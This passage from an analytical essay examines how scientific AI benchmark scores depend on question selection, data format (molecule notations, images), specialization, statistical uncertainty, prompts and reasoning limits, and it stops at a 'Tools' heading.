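HLE is still useful. If one model scores 8% and its successor 25% on the same questions, the successor can answer more of them. But a score of 8% in January 2025 did not mean that a model could answer only 8% of expert questions in general. A model used in the screening is also at a disadvantage against one that wasn't, because the filter removed the questions it could answer.

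Comparing fields is even harder. Suppose the screening models were strong in physics and weak in chemistry. The filter would remove most of the submitted physics questions and keep most of the chemistry ones, so the remaining questions in each field would be ones the models fail. The models could then score equally low in both fields despite the large difference in ability.

### The contrast between exams in one survey

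A figure in *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* compares MMLU-Pro scores with HLE and *Scientists' First Exam* scores in each field for leading closed-source models of the time. *Scientists' First Exam* (2025) tests models that accept images. The survey notes the large gap in scores and concludes that models excel at general knowledge but struggle with deep scientific reasoning and expertise.

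The three tests differ in much more than depth:

| Test | Scores in the figure | Data | Answers and marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 80–95% | text | one letter out of up to ten, matched by software |
| HLE | 2–10% for most models | text, plus an image in about 14% of questions | mostly short answers, marked by a language model |
| Scientists' First Exam | 20–40% outside materials science | text and images | visual tasks, scored by overlap with the right region, similarity of wording or a language model's judgement |

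The two exams also selected their questions differently. MMLU-Pro screened questions with small models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The models in the survey's figure are far stronger, so the filter left in many questions that they can answer. HLE screened questions with models close to those in the figure. Even if both exams had started from the same pool of questions, HLE scores would have been much lower.

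"General knowledge" also describes MMLU-Pro poorly, because its scores depend heavily on step-by-step reasoning. HLE contains many questions about obscure facts, and a model can get the hummingbird bone question wrong without being weak at reasoning.

A fairer test of the survey's conclusion would change only the depth of the questions. SuperGPQA comes fairly close, because its easy and hard questions have the same format and marking. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in its results, scored 63.6% on the easy questions and 56.9% on the hard ones, a drop of 7 points. GPT-4o, which was not trained in long reasoning, dropped by 33 points. Depth clearly matters, but the gap between MMLU-Pro and HLE is at least 70 points. HLE's questions are probably deeper than a textbook's hard problems, which would account for some of the remaining difference but seems unlikely to account for all of it.

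GPQA-Diamond results also suggest that a lack of expertise is not the main reason for low HLE scores. GPQA-Diamond questions need expert knowledge and several steps of reasoning, yet GPT-5 scored 86% on them.

Some of the low scores on Scientists' First Exam may be technical failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores zero on several tasks where Claude 3 Opus, an older and weaker model, scores between 15% and 33%. A failed run or an answer in the wrong format is a more plausible cause than a lack of knowledge. An average over a field would hide these zeros.

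The survey correctly reports that these models did worse on HLE and Scientists' First Exam. It also discusses the differences in format, but the figure can't show which of the differences caused the gap.

The contrast also went out of date quickly. *ReThinker* reports a score of about 25.4% for Grok-4, a model from 2025, on the text-only part of HLE, well above the survey's range of 2–10%. Scores on GPQA-Diamond had already risen in the same way. GPT-4 scored 39% when that benchmark came out, less than half of GPT-5's score. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since Grok-4 and GPT-5, so these numbers understate what current models can do. Phan and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. The fast rise in scores suggests that the early low ones did not come from a lasting inability to reason about science.

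### What a field average hides

Song and colleagues started from research instead of exams when they built Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), a benchmark that covers biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts in each field chose research projects that interested them and broke these down into recurring tasks, called scenarios. The 43 scenarios include predicting the product of a reaction and choosing how to deliver a gene-editing tool into cells. The team took questions from existing datasets where it could and wrote the others by hand, and a panel had to agree that each question was valid and its answer correct. SDE also includes whole research projects, but these results concern only the questions.

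GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis but only 0.23 on working out structures from NMR spectra. Both tasks are chemistry, and its average for the field was 0.60. Someone relying on that average would underestimate GPT-5 at retrosynthesis and badly overestimate it at interpreting spectra. The tests are small, with 48 retrosynthesis questions and 31 on NMR, so each score could easily be off by about ten points, but chance can't explain a 62-point gap.

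The choice of scenarios also affects what a field's score measures. SDE's biology section has ten scenarios of 20 questions each, and five of the scenarios involve small molecules, with tasks such as completing a fragment or predicting a compound's numerical properties. Another benchmark would probably classify these as chemistry, and SDE itself puts a scenario on estimating molecular properties under chemistry. In materials science, 140 of the 486 questions are about classifying materials by safety. If each question counts equally, a model that is good at this one task has a large advantage in the materials science score.

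In one of the small-molecule scenarios, the model has to judge whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for whether a drug is likely to work when swallowed. This mostly requires counting and estimating features of the molecule. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.65, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 1.00. The two models share the same base, so the difference probably comes from reasoning rather than from knowing more biology.

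The models largely share the same strengths and weaknesses. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of them was above 0.8, so a scenario that was hard for one was usually hard for the others. All four also made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data is the cause. Taking the majority answer from several models would help little on such questions.

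This pattern also helps explain why field averages look so informative. If all the leading models are good at retrosynthesis and bad at NMR, chemistry will look easy for AI on a benchmark with many retrosynthesis questions and hard on one with many NMR questions. Models from different companies would show the same result on either benchmark, so it would seem like a fact about the field.

Song and colleagues contrast SDE's scores with GPT-5's 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond and see a gap between exam questions and questions from research. This comparison has some of the same problems as the survey's figure. They describe some SDE tasks, such as inferring a metal atom's oxidation state from a structure alone, as practically impossible for human experts without software, so part of the gap may come from a lack of tools. The two kinds of question also overlap, since some of SDE's questions come from existing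 benchmarks, including GPQA. Comparing SDE's scenarios with each other is more convincing, because the same team wrote and marked all of them.

### How common vague labels are

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often a benchmark's name implies more than its questions can support. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini removed clearly off-topic papers, and 29 human reviewers selected the final 445 benchmarks and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

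Most of these answers are one person's judgement. To check them, two reviewers read the same random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as random answers would and 1 if they always agree. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

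About 78% of the benchmarks define the ability they are meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested. That would be 37% of all the benchmarks, although a later passage applies the 47.8% to the whole set. "Reasoning" was the most common ability, at 18.5% of benchmarks, and people disagree about what it includes. The label "chemistry" is even less specific about what a model has to do.

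Many developers also used whatever questions were at hand, a practice called convenience sampling. According to the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it alone and another 27.0% used it for part of their questions, which makes 39.3% in total, but the recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 36.9% used tasks that only represent real ones, such as exam-style science questions, and 40.7% used tasks that developers had constructed for the test.

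These percentages describe language model benchmarks in general, not only scientific ones. The review ends in 2024, so it doesn't include HLE, SuperGPQA or SDE. It also covers only AI conferences, and benchmarks in chemistry or medical journals might do better or worse. But SDE and SuperGPQA both let readers see results for much narrower categories than a whole field, which suggests that newer scientific benchmarks have improved in at least this respect.

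### Why broad exams are still useful

The most obvious advantage of broad exams over current research-based tests is coverage. SuperGPQA includes at least 50 questions in each of its disciplines, which range from oceanography to veterinary medicine. SDE has nothing on earth science or engineering, and some of its scenarios have only five questions. Adding a field to a research-based test means finding experts who will describe their research and agree on the answers. Broad exams can draw on textbooks with worked problems, which already exist for almost every subject.

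Software can also mark multiple-choice answers at almost no cost by comparing letters, and a model with 7 billion parameters can complete all of MMLU-Pro in 20 to 30 minutes on NVIDIA A100 processors. Researchers can therefore test every new version of a model, or many versions during training. Bean and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions can be gamed and rarely resemble real use. Free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to mark.

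Broad exams give fairly repeatable results too. MMLU-Pro tested 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores usually varied by about 2 points, and by 3.7 at most. On the older MMLU, scores usually varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. SuperGPQA ran a similar test with 24 prompts. The standard deviation was about 0.3 points for the largest model tested (72 billion parameters).

Tests with more questions give more precise scores. SuperGPQA has 1,769 chemistry questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error for GPT-5's score on the 31 NMR questions in SDE is about 7.6 points. SuperGPQA is therefore much better for checking whether a new version of a model has become slightly worse at chemistry overall. But the 31 NMR questions are enough to show that GPT-5 usually fails at one specific task, which an average over a whole field could not show.

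## What changes when the data are molecules, sequences or images?

Even two tests of the same narrow task can give different scores if they present the data in different forms. A test can present a molecule as a name, a string of symbols, a list of atoms and bonds, or a picture. A model that handles one of these forms well may fail with another.

### One molecule in four forms

L-alanine is an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Without its hydrogens, it has three carbon atoms, one nitrogen and two oxygens, joined by five bonds.

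| Form | L-alanine | What it makes easy | What it makes hard | Models that accept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid | matching the molecule to written descriptions | counting atoms, working out joined rings | any language model |
| SMILES string | C[C@H](N)C(=O)O | compact storage, seeing charges | following branches and rings | language models, including chemistry models trained on strings |
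| Graph | a list of six atoms and five bonds | counting atoms, tracing connections | keeping the input short | graph neural networks; language models if the list is written as text |
| Drawing | lines for bonds, letters for N and O, a wedge for handedness | seeing the overall shape, at least for people | recovering every atom and bond exactly | models with an image component |

*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) explains that software writes a SMILES string by starting at any atom and following the bonds. Parentheses mark branches, and digits mark where a ring closes. Because the starting atom is arbitrary, C(C(=O)O)(N)C and CC(N)C(=O)O both describe the atoms and bonds of alanine. Neither string records handedness, so they don't distinguish L-alanine from its mirror image, D-alanine.

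When the notation includes handedness, the strings for the two molecules differ by a single @. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compares nine notations using L-alanine as its example, but the string it prints, C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O, is D-alanine. So this notation is also easy for people to get wrong.

Language models have a further difficulty because they receive text in tokens. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAM* that open models often cut SMILES strings into pieces such as "OC" and "([", which don't correspond to chemical units. The number of tokens also depends on how the molecule is written. With the tokenizer of one Qwen3 model, Raja and colleagues counted about 28 tokens for a typical molecule in SMILES and 47 for its systematic name. Atom-and-bond lists were among the longest forms.

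A notation can also contain the answer to a question. InChI, a notation designed for identifying molecules in databases, starts with the molecular formula. For alanine this is C3H7NO2, so a model can give the number of carbons by copying the 3. In Raja and colleagues' atom-counting test, InChI was the best notation, or tied for best, for 12 of 16 models.

### Models that need an added component

Suppose that an exam asks whether a certain protein breaks down penicillin. A chat model can read the question and the protein's sequence, a string with one letter per amino acid, and write "yes". Many protein models are encoders, like SciBERT, but they can read only the sequence, not the question. They output a vector x, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, from which an added layer, often called a head, computes

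ŷ = w · x + b

A value above zero counts as "yes". Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to proteins whose answers they know. The score now depends on the encoder, the head and the labelled examples. Giving a chat model the question without any examples is a different test, even on the same proteins.

A chest X-ray model such as CheXzero measures how well an image matches a short phrase. To give it a multiple-choice exam, someone has to rewrite each option as a phrase and take the best match as the model's answer, so the wording can affect the score. A text-only chat model needs a person or another program to describe the X-ray. In chat models that accept images, a built-in encoder turns the image into numbers, and a projector converts these into a form that the language model can use.

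The choice of component can change the score a lot. Raja and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on two molecular properties, fat solubility and polar surface area. They fitted a linear head to the model's internal representations and also prompted the model for estimates. The prompted estimates correlated much more strongly with the correct values for every notation, so testing only the linear head would have underestimated the model.

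Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, give an example with images. Their benchmark consists of competition-level chemistry problems with figures. In one condition, models received text descriptions of the figures, written by the benchmark's developers. In another, the models could call a separate image reader, Qwen3-VL, which turned the figures into text. These are the shares of points earned when models solved whole problems:

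| Model | Developers' descriptions | With the image reader | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 23.5 | 52.0 | +28.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0 | 36.7 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 33.8 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.5 | 46.2 | −15.4 |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest score of all nine models with the developers' descriptions and the highest with the reader. Every model used the same reader, so its effect on scores differed between models. GLM-5.2's gain of 28.5 points is surprising because the developers' descriptions were written for the purpose. The reader is itself a capable model and may have done some of the chemistry for GLM-5.2, but the comparison can't confirm this. Claude ran in different software from the other models, which makes its rank less certain, but its two scores should still be comparable with each other.

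### The same content as text and as an image

To measure the effect of form alone, researchers have to keep the question and the information fixed. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in chemistry and materials science with MaCBench, in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. For some tasks, they gave the models the same information once as an image and once as text, and averaged the scores over five runs.

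The models did better with text on every task tested both ways. One task was to identify a peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern, which materials scientists use to work out how atoms are arranged in a crystal. The models performed nearly 35% better when they received the peak positions as text. When they calculated a crystal's volume from its dimensions, the difference was only four percentage points.

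The two tasks need different amounts of image reading. Both versions gave the crystal's dimensions as numbers, so the models only had to recognize the digits. To find a peak in a plot, a model has to compare it with the axis, whereas the text version gives the peak's position. The larger gap therefore mostly shows how badly these models measured things in plots.

MaCBench also found large differences among tasks that all used images. The models matched hand-drawn molecules to SMILES strings with an average accuracy of 0.80, but scored only 0.24 when naming the relationship between two isomers (molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements), where random guessing would have scored about 0.14. The models could apparently recognize a drawing well enough to choose its string from a list, but could not compare two structures in detail. All four models date from 2024, so these scores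 are a poor guide to current models.

*SEAM* repeated the comparison in 2025 with 21 models and a stricter design. In its chemistry section, models saw each molecule either as a SMILES string or as a diagram that software had drawn from the same string. There were 800 questions with four options each. *ChemArgus* compared images with the developers' descriptions in 2026, using seven models. Some of the results, in percent:

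| Test | Model | Text | Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SEAM*, chemistry | GPT-5 | 91.0 | 75.8 |
| *SEAM*, chemistry | Claude 4.1 Opus | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| *SEAM*, chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| *ChemArgus*, whole problems | Claude Opus 5 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| *ChemArgus*, whole problems | GPT-5.6-Sol | 29.8 | 23.2 |
| *ChemArgus*, whole problems | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 48.5 |

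In *SEAM*, GPT-5 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7 points when molecules are given as SMILES strings and trails it by 5 when they are given as diagrams, so which model looks better at chemistry depends on the format. Nineteen of the 21 models did better with strings, and the two exceptions were small models that scored close to chance with them. These results don't fit the paper's statement that models often did about as well or slightly better with diagrams in chemistry.

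The gap also depends on the field. GPT-5 scored 80.6% on music questions with written notation and 34.3% with sheet music, but in chess it did slightly better with pictures of the board. A benchmark that uses text in one field and images in another could therefore make a model look much weaker in the second than it is.

By 2026 some models had closed the gap between text and images. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored slightly higher on whole *ChemArgus* problems with images than with text, while the other four scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with images. The gap seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than inherent in images.

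The way a molecule is written as text can also change a score. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) introduced MolJSON, which lists a molecule's atoms and bonds explicitly. They gave GPT-5 molecules with two halogen atoms and asked how many bonds lay on the shortest path between them. All 2,919 molecules entered the PubChem database after GPT-5's release, so the model was less likely to have seen them. It answered 98.5% correctly with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with systematic names. The answers with MolJSON also used a little over half as many tokens as those with SMILES, probably because the model didn't have to work out which atoms were bonded first.

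The differences were larger when GPT-5 had to write a molecule. When it designed molecules to fit a set of constraints, it succeeded 95.3% of the time in MolJSON and 64.0% in SMILES. It read SMILES quite well, converting 92.3% of SMILES strings to MolJSON correctly, so its weak point was writing the notation. A chemistry benchmark that accepts only SMILES answers would count many of these failures as errors in chemistry.

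Runcie and colleagues designed MolJSON themselves and chose tasks that suit it, namely ones that depend on connections between atoms. Raja and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found no notation that was best for all of them, so no single notation would make a chemistry test fair to every model and task. Explicit lists worked best for telling similar structures apart, but systematic names were best or tied for best with all 16 models for matching molecules to written descriptions.

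### Questions that don't need their images

A test with images measures image reading only if models need the images to answer. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that many questions in MMMU, a popular collection of college-level questions with images, can be answered without them. One question shows a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, and asks for the five stages of infection in order. Only one of the four options starts with attachment and then penetration, so anyone who knows the order can answer without the image.

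To remove such questions, Yue and colleagues gave MMMU to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to ten and removed 70 of them during human review. They also made a second version in which the whole question appears in a photo or screenshot.

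GPT-4o's results show the effect of each step. It scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. Part of the drop from 64.7% to 54.0% is due to guessing, which would give 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the longer lists. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it must have known about 53% of them:

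(64.7 − 24.9) / (100 − 24.9) ≈ 0.53

With the longer lists, it would score about 59% (53 + 47 × 0.128). Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain about half of the drop. The rest probably comes from wrong options that were harder to rule out.

The filter could only remove questions that the text-only models of 2024 could answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, without giving them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. Medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer this way.

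That percentage somewhat overstates the problem because it includes blind guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses at random without them would still keep 42% of its accuracy. But guessing can't explain another of the team's results. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

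The small model must have learned patterns in the questions and options, such as which findings are common or how correct options tend to be worded. If a multimodal model uses the same patterns, its score rises even though it is no better at reading X-rays. This inflation varies between models, since a model trained on similar questions will have learned more of the patterns.

Keeping a high score without images doesn't prove that a model ignores them when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the same behaviour, treats matching answers with and without the image as only indirect evidence, because an answer alone doesn't show what it was based on. Similarly, a doctor might guess a diagnosis from a patient's history and then use the scan to confirm it.

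In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the image-removal test on newer models and laboratory data such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures. While building the benchmark, they had removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from the text alone. They then gave 28 models the same 1,116 questions with and without images. Without images, average accuracy fell by 14.5 points, from 35.5% to 21.0%, so the models kept about 59% of their score. For ten of the models, the two versions of the test also differed in details such as the format of the options. The other 18 models dropped by about 17 points on average.

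| Model | With images | Without images | Declined because the image was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored almost equally with images, but GPT-6 Astra scored far lower without them. It declined to answer nearly half of the text-only questions because the image was missing, which was sensible but was scored as wrong. On the remaining questions it was right about 38% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini, although it may have answered mainly the easier ones. A large drop without images can come from relying on them or from declining to guess, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra made better use of the images.

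Another way to test this is to show models the wrong image. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 open-ended questions about organic synthesis, and the average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models had no list of options to exploit, but a wrong image can mislead them, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the one in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Still, both experiments show that a substantial part of the models' scores depended on the images.

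### Specialized and general-purpose models on the same data

A fair test of specialization would compare a model with an otherwise identical one that had no scientific training. Raja and colleagues came close with ChemDFM-v2.0 and ChemDFM-R, two chemistry models built from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-14B. The starting model, its size, the questions and the notation were the same. The main difference was the additional training, which in ChemDFM-R also included reasoning. With SMILES, the models had these accuracies:

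| Task | Qwen2.5-14B | ChemDFM-v2.0 | ChemDFM-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the molecule that fits a description | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Recognizing forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Recognizing forms that differ in charge | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

These gains are large, but some may have little to do with chemistry. The last two tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Qwen2.5-14B scored about half that, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The extra training may have taught the ChemDFM models to answer in the expected format as well as to recognize molecules.

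The gains also depended on the notation. When models had to write a molecule from a description, ChemDFM-R had the most exact matches of all 16 models in SMILES, but produced no valid molecules in InChI, MolJSON or CML, an older atom-and-bond format. GPT-5.4-Mini, a general-purpose model, did slightly worse in SMILES but still produced some valid molecules in MolJSON and CML. ChemDFM-R would therefore look better at chemistry on a benchmark that used only SMILES than on one that used several notations. ether0, another chemistry model, did worse on nearly every task than the general-purpose model it was built from.

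Specialization helps more clearly when models turn drawings of molecules into SMILES. In *MolSight* (2026), general-purpose models did worst, chemistry-adapted ones did better, and dedicated recognition tools did better still. The paper's own model came first, perhaps partly because it was trained on 95,000 molecules from the same database as the test set.

On the laboratory questions of *Science Edge Evaluation*, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. Han and colleagues gave all the models the same questions and scored them the same way, but did not match them for size, training or settings, and they call the comparison observational. The four specialized models all come from the Intern series, so the result may reflect one developer's models rather than specialization in general.

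The image-removal results suggest that Qwen3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, outscored Intern-S2, the best of the four, because it made better use of images, not because it knew more science. With images, Qwen3.8 Flash scored 36.6% and Intern-S2 scored 32.8%. On text alone, they scored about the same, at 20.4% and 20.7%. Intern-S1 Pro lost less than one point without images, so it was getting almost nothing from them.

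### Is reading the data part of scientific ability?

One could object that separating notation from science is artificial, because chemists use structural diagrams and spectra every day, and someone who can't read them can't do the work. Han and colleagues' analysis of 19,595 wrong answers supports this view. The most common main cause was imprecise reading of images, and its median share of errors across models was 33.4%. A model that knows what a peak in a spectrum means but misreads its position will still reach the wrong conclusion.

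The usual reply is that reading and reasoning failures have different causes and need different fixes. If GPT-5 designs a suitable molecule but can't write it in SMILES, a short program can convert its MolJSON answer to SMILES, but no such program exists for a model that doesn't understand the constraints. *MolReps* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research on molecules, which mostly treated notations as interchangeable inputs without checking how well a model understood each one.

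A simple formula shows what a single score hides. Let r be the probability that a model reads an image correctly, s its accuracy when it has done so, and g its accuracy when it has not. Then

score = r·s + (1 − r)·g

Suppose two models both have g = 0.25. The first reads 95% of images correctly and answers 60% of the questions about those images correctly. The second reads only half of the images correctly but answers 90% of the questions about those correctly. Both score about 0.58. With perfect image reading, the first would score 0.60 and the second 0.90. A developer who saw only the equal scores wouldn't know that the first model needs better reasoning and the second needs a better image component.

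Evaluators can estimate s by giving models the same questions in a form they read reliably. This works well for molecules, because software can convert between diagrams, strings and atom lists without changing the structure. It works less well for a chest X-ray or a microscope image, because whoever writes the description has to decide which shadows or textures matter, which may be most of the expert's work. A high score on such descriptions would show that a model can reason from an expert's observations, but not that it could make those observations itself.

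For molecules, then, I would want both scores published side by side, as *ChemArgus* does for its figures.

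## How much of a score comes from test conditions and chance?

A model's score can change even if the questions and the form of the data stay the same. Part of the change is chance, and the rest comes from test conditions such as the prompt, the reasoning budget, the tools and the grader. The variation due to chance is easy to calculate, which makes it a useful baseline for judging the size of the other effects.

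### How far luck can move a score

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5 scored 86% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, which gives a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 81% to 91%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates the interval by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on all of them. Chance affects the score through both the developers' draw of questions and the answers the model happens to give. Evaluators can reduce the second effect by asking each question several times. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model, asking twice cuts the score's variance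 by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. With 198 such questions, repeats can bring the standard error down from 3.6 points to 2.1 at best.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0, which some evaluators do in the hope of making answers repeatable. Suppose a model normally gets one true/false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Its score would then depend more on which questions were chosen, and repeating the test can't remove that source of chance. Answers can also still vary at temperature 0. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware among the other causes of variation between runs.

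The formula also fails on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that error bars of this kind usually understate the uncertainty badly when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model gets five out of five right, as could happen in the smallest scenarios of Song and colleagues' SDE, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 57% to 100%.

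### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 170 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 158, so A leads by 6.1 points. If an analyst combines the two models' separate standard errors, the difference has a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from −1.3 to +13.5, which includes zero.

But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose A alone was right on 18 questions, B alone on 6, and they were both right or both wrong on the remaining 174. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences, which here gives 2.4 points and an interval from 1.3 to 10.8. A's lead is now statistically significant. The gain comes from the last term in

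Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

which is larger the more the two models agree on which questions are hard. Nobody can calculate it from the two percentages in a table, so developers would have to publish the marks for each question.

Even paired comparisons can reliably detect only large gaps. Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that the smallest gap a 198-question test can detect four times in five is 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten answers. (An error in the covariance makes both figures slightly too high, and the stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.) By this standard, the 1.9-point gap between Intern-S1-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the 30 problems of AIME-2025 is much too small to show which model is better.

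Grouped questions make a score less precise than the formula suggests. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Science tests with several questions about one spectrum, protein or figure have the same problem.

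Comparing many fields at once creates false differences. If two models are equally good and an analyst tests each of SDE's 43 scenarios at the usual 5% level, about two will show a significant difference by chance. The chance of at least one is 89% if the tests are independent. A common correction is Holm's method, in which the analyst sorts the results by p-value and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/43, the next below 0.05/42 and so on, stopping at the first failure. These stricter thresholds also leave smaller real differences undetected. Few tables apply any correction. *SciWorkBench* names a different best agent in each of three groups of fields, but in physics the best leads the next by 57.2 to 56.2, and the whole benchmark has only 98 tasks.

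### Prompt wording and number of attempts

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, already an old model, each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times under each of four prompts. A prompt that began politely and one that began with "I order you" produced nearly the same score over the whole test. On single questions, though, the share of correct answers differed by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Some large differences would appear by chance among 198 questions, but 17 of the 20 that the paper lists would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for the number of questions compared. The differences cancel out over a long test but are less likely to do so over the 20 questions of a typical SDE biology scenario.

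Prompts also used to differ in their use of worked examples, as in the results table of *MMLU-Pro*, but none of the four GPQA-Diamond templates that Epoch AI compared includes any.

The rule for counting a question as correct mattered much more than politeness in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. These are GPT-4o's approximate scores with and without an instruction on how to format the answer:

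| A question counts as correct if GPT-4o is right in | With format instruction | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all 100 attempts | 30% | 22% |
| at least 90 attempts | 36% | 30% |
| at least 51 attempts | 47% | 46% |

With the format instruction, the score varies by about 17 points depending on the scoring rule. The instruction seems to raise the score by 8 or 9 points under the strictest rule and by almost nothing under the loosest. GPT-4o did far better than random guessing even under the strictest rule, because a guesser would practically never get a question right on all 100 attempts. Meincke and colleagues report that it did not significantly beat guessing under that rule, but they compared it with 25%, which is what a guesser scores on a single attempt.

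Other developers go the opposite way and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has probability q of being right on each of k independent attempts, then

average score = q, at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k, all successes = q^k

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt (q = 0.5) and makes five independent attempts (k = 5), its expected score is 50% when averaged over attempts, 97% if one success is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed. Reporting only the best attempt hides differences in reliability. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a benchmark for discovery tasks, most models' best scores were close together, but their average scores varied a lot.

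### Reasoning budgets and length limits

Letting a model reason can raise its score, as it did by 19 points for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. But a length limit that stops the model before it finishes reasoning can change the score far more than any choice of prompt wording.

*The Metanym Game* (2026) ran GPQA-Diamond on twelve models. On the first pass, a limit on reply length left 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 replies without a readable answer. Gemini got 82 of the other 95 right, so counting the unreadable replies as wrong would have given it 41%. The team raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and asked the 103 questions again, which added 78 correct answers and brought the score to 80.8%. That score still counts 13 unreadable replies as wrong. If Gemini had done as well on those 13 questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 86%.

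A limit of this kind doesn't affect all models equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost far fewer replies, and when the team repeated those questions, it got only 59% right, compared with 82% of its first-pass replies. The lost replies were apparently to harder questions, so leaving them out would have inflated its score.

The company that hosts a model can also affect how much it reasons. Epoch AI found that one host did not receive the requested reasoning effort for gpt-oss 120B, so the model performed the same at all three settings. Even without such errors, developers often compare models at different settings. *SciWorkBench* ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum thinking depth, Claude Opus 5 at "high", and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at "medium". These labels don't mean the same amount of reasoning for every company's models, but the difference in scores between the two GPT models partly reflects their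 settings.

### Tools

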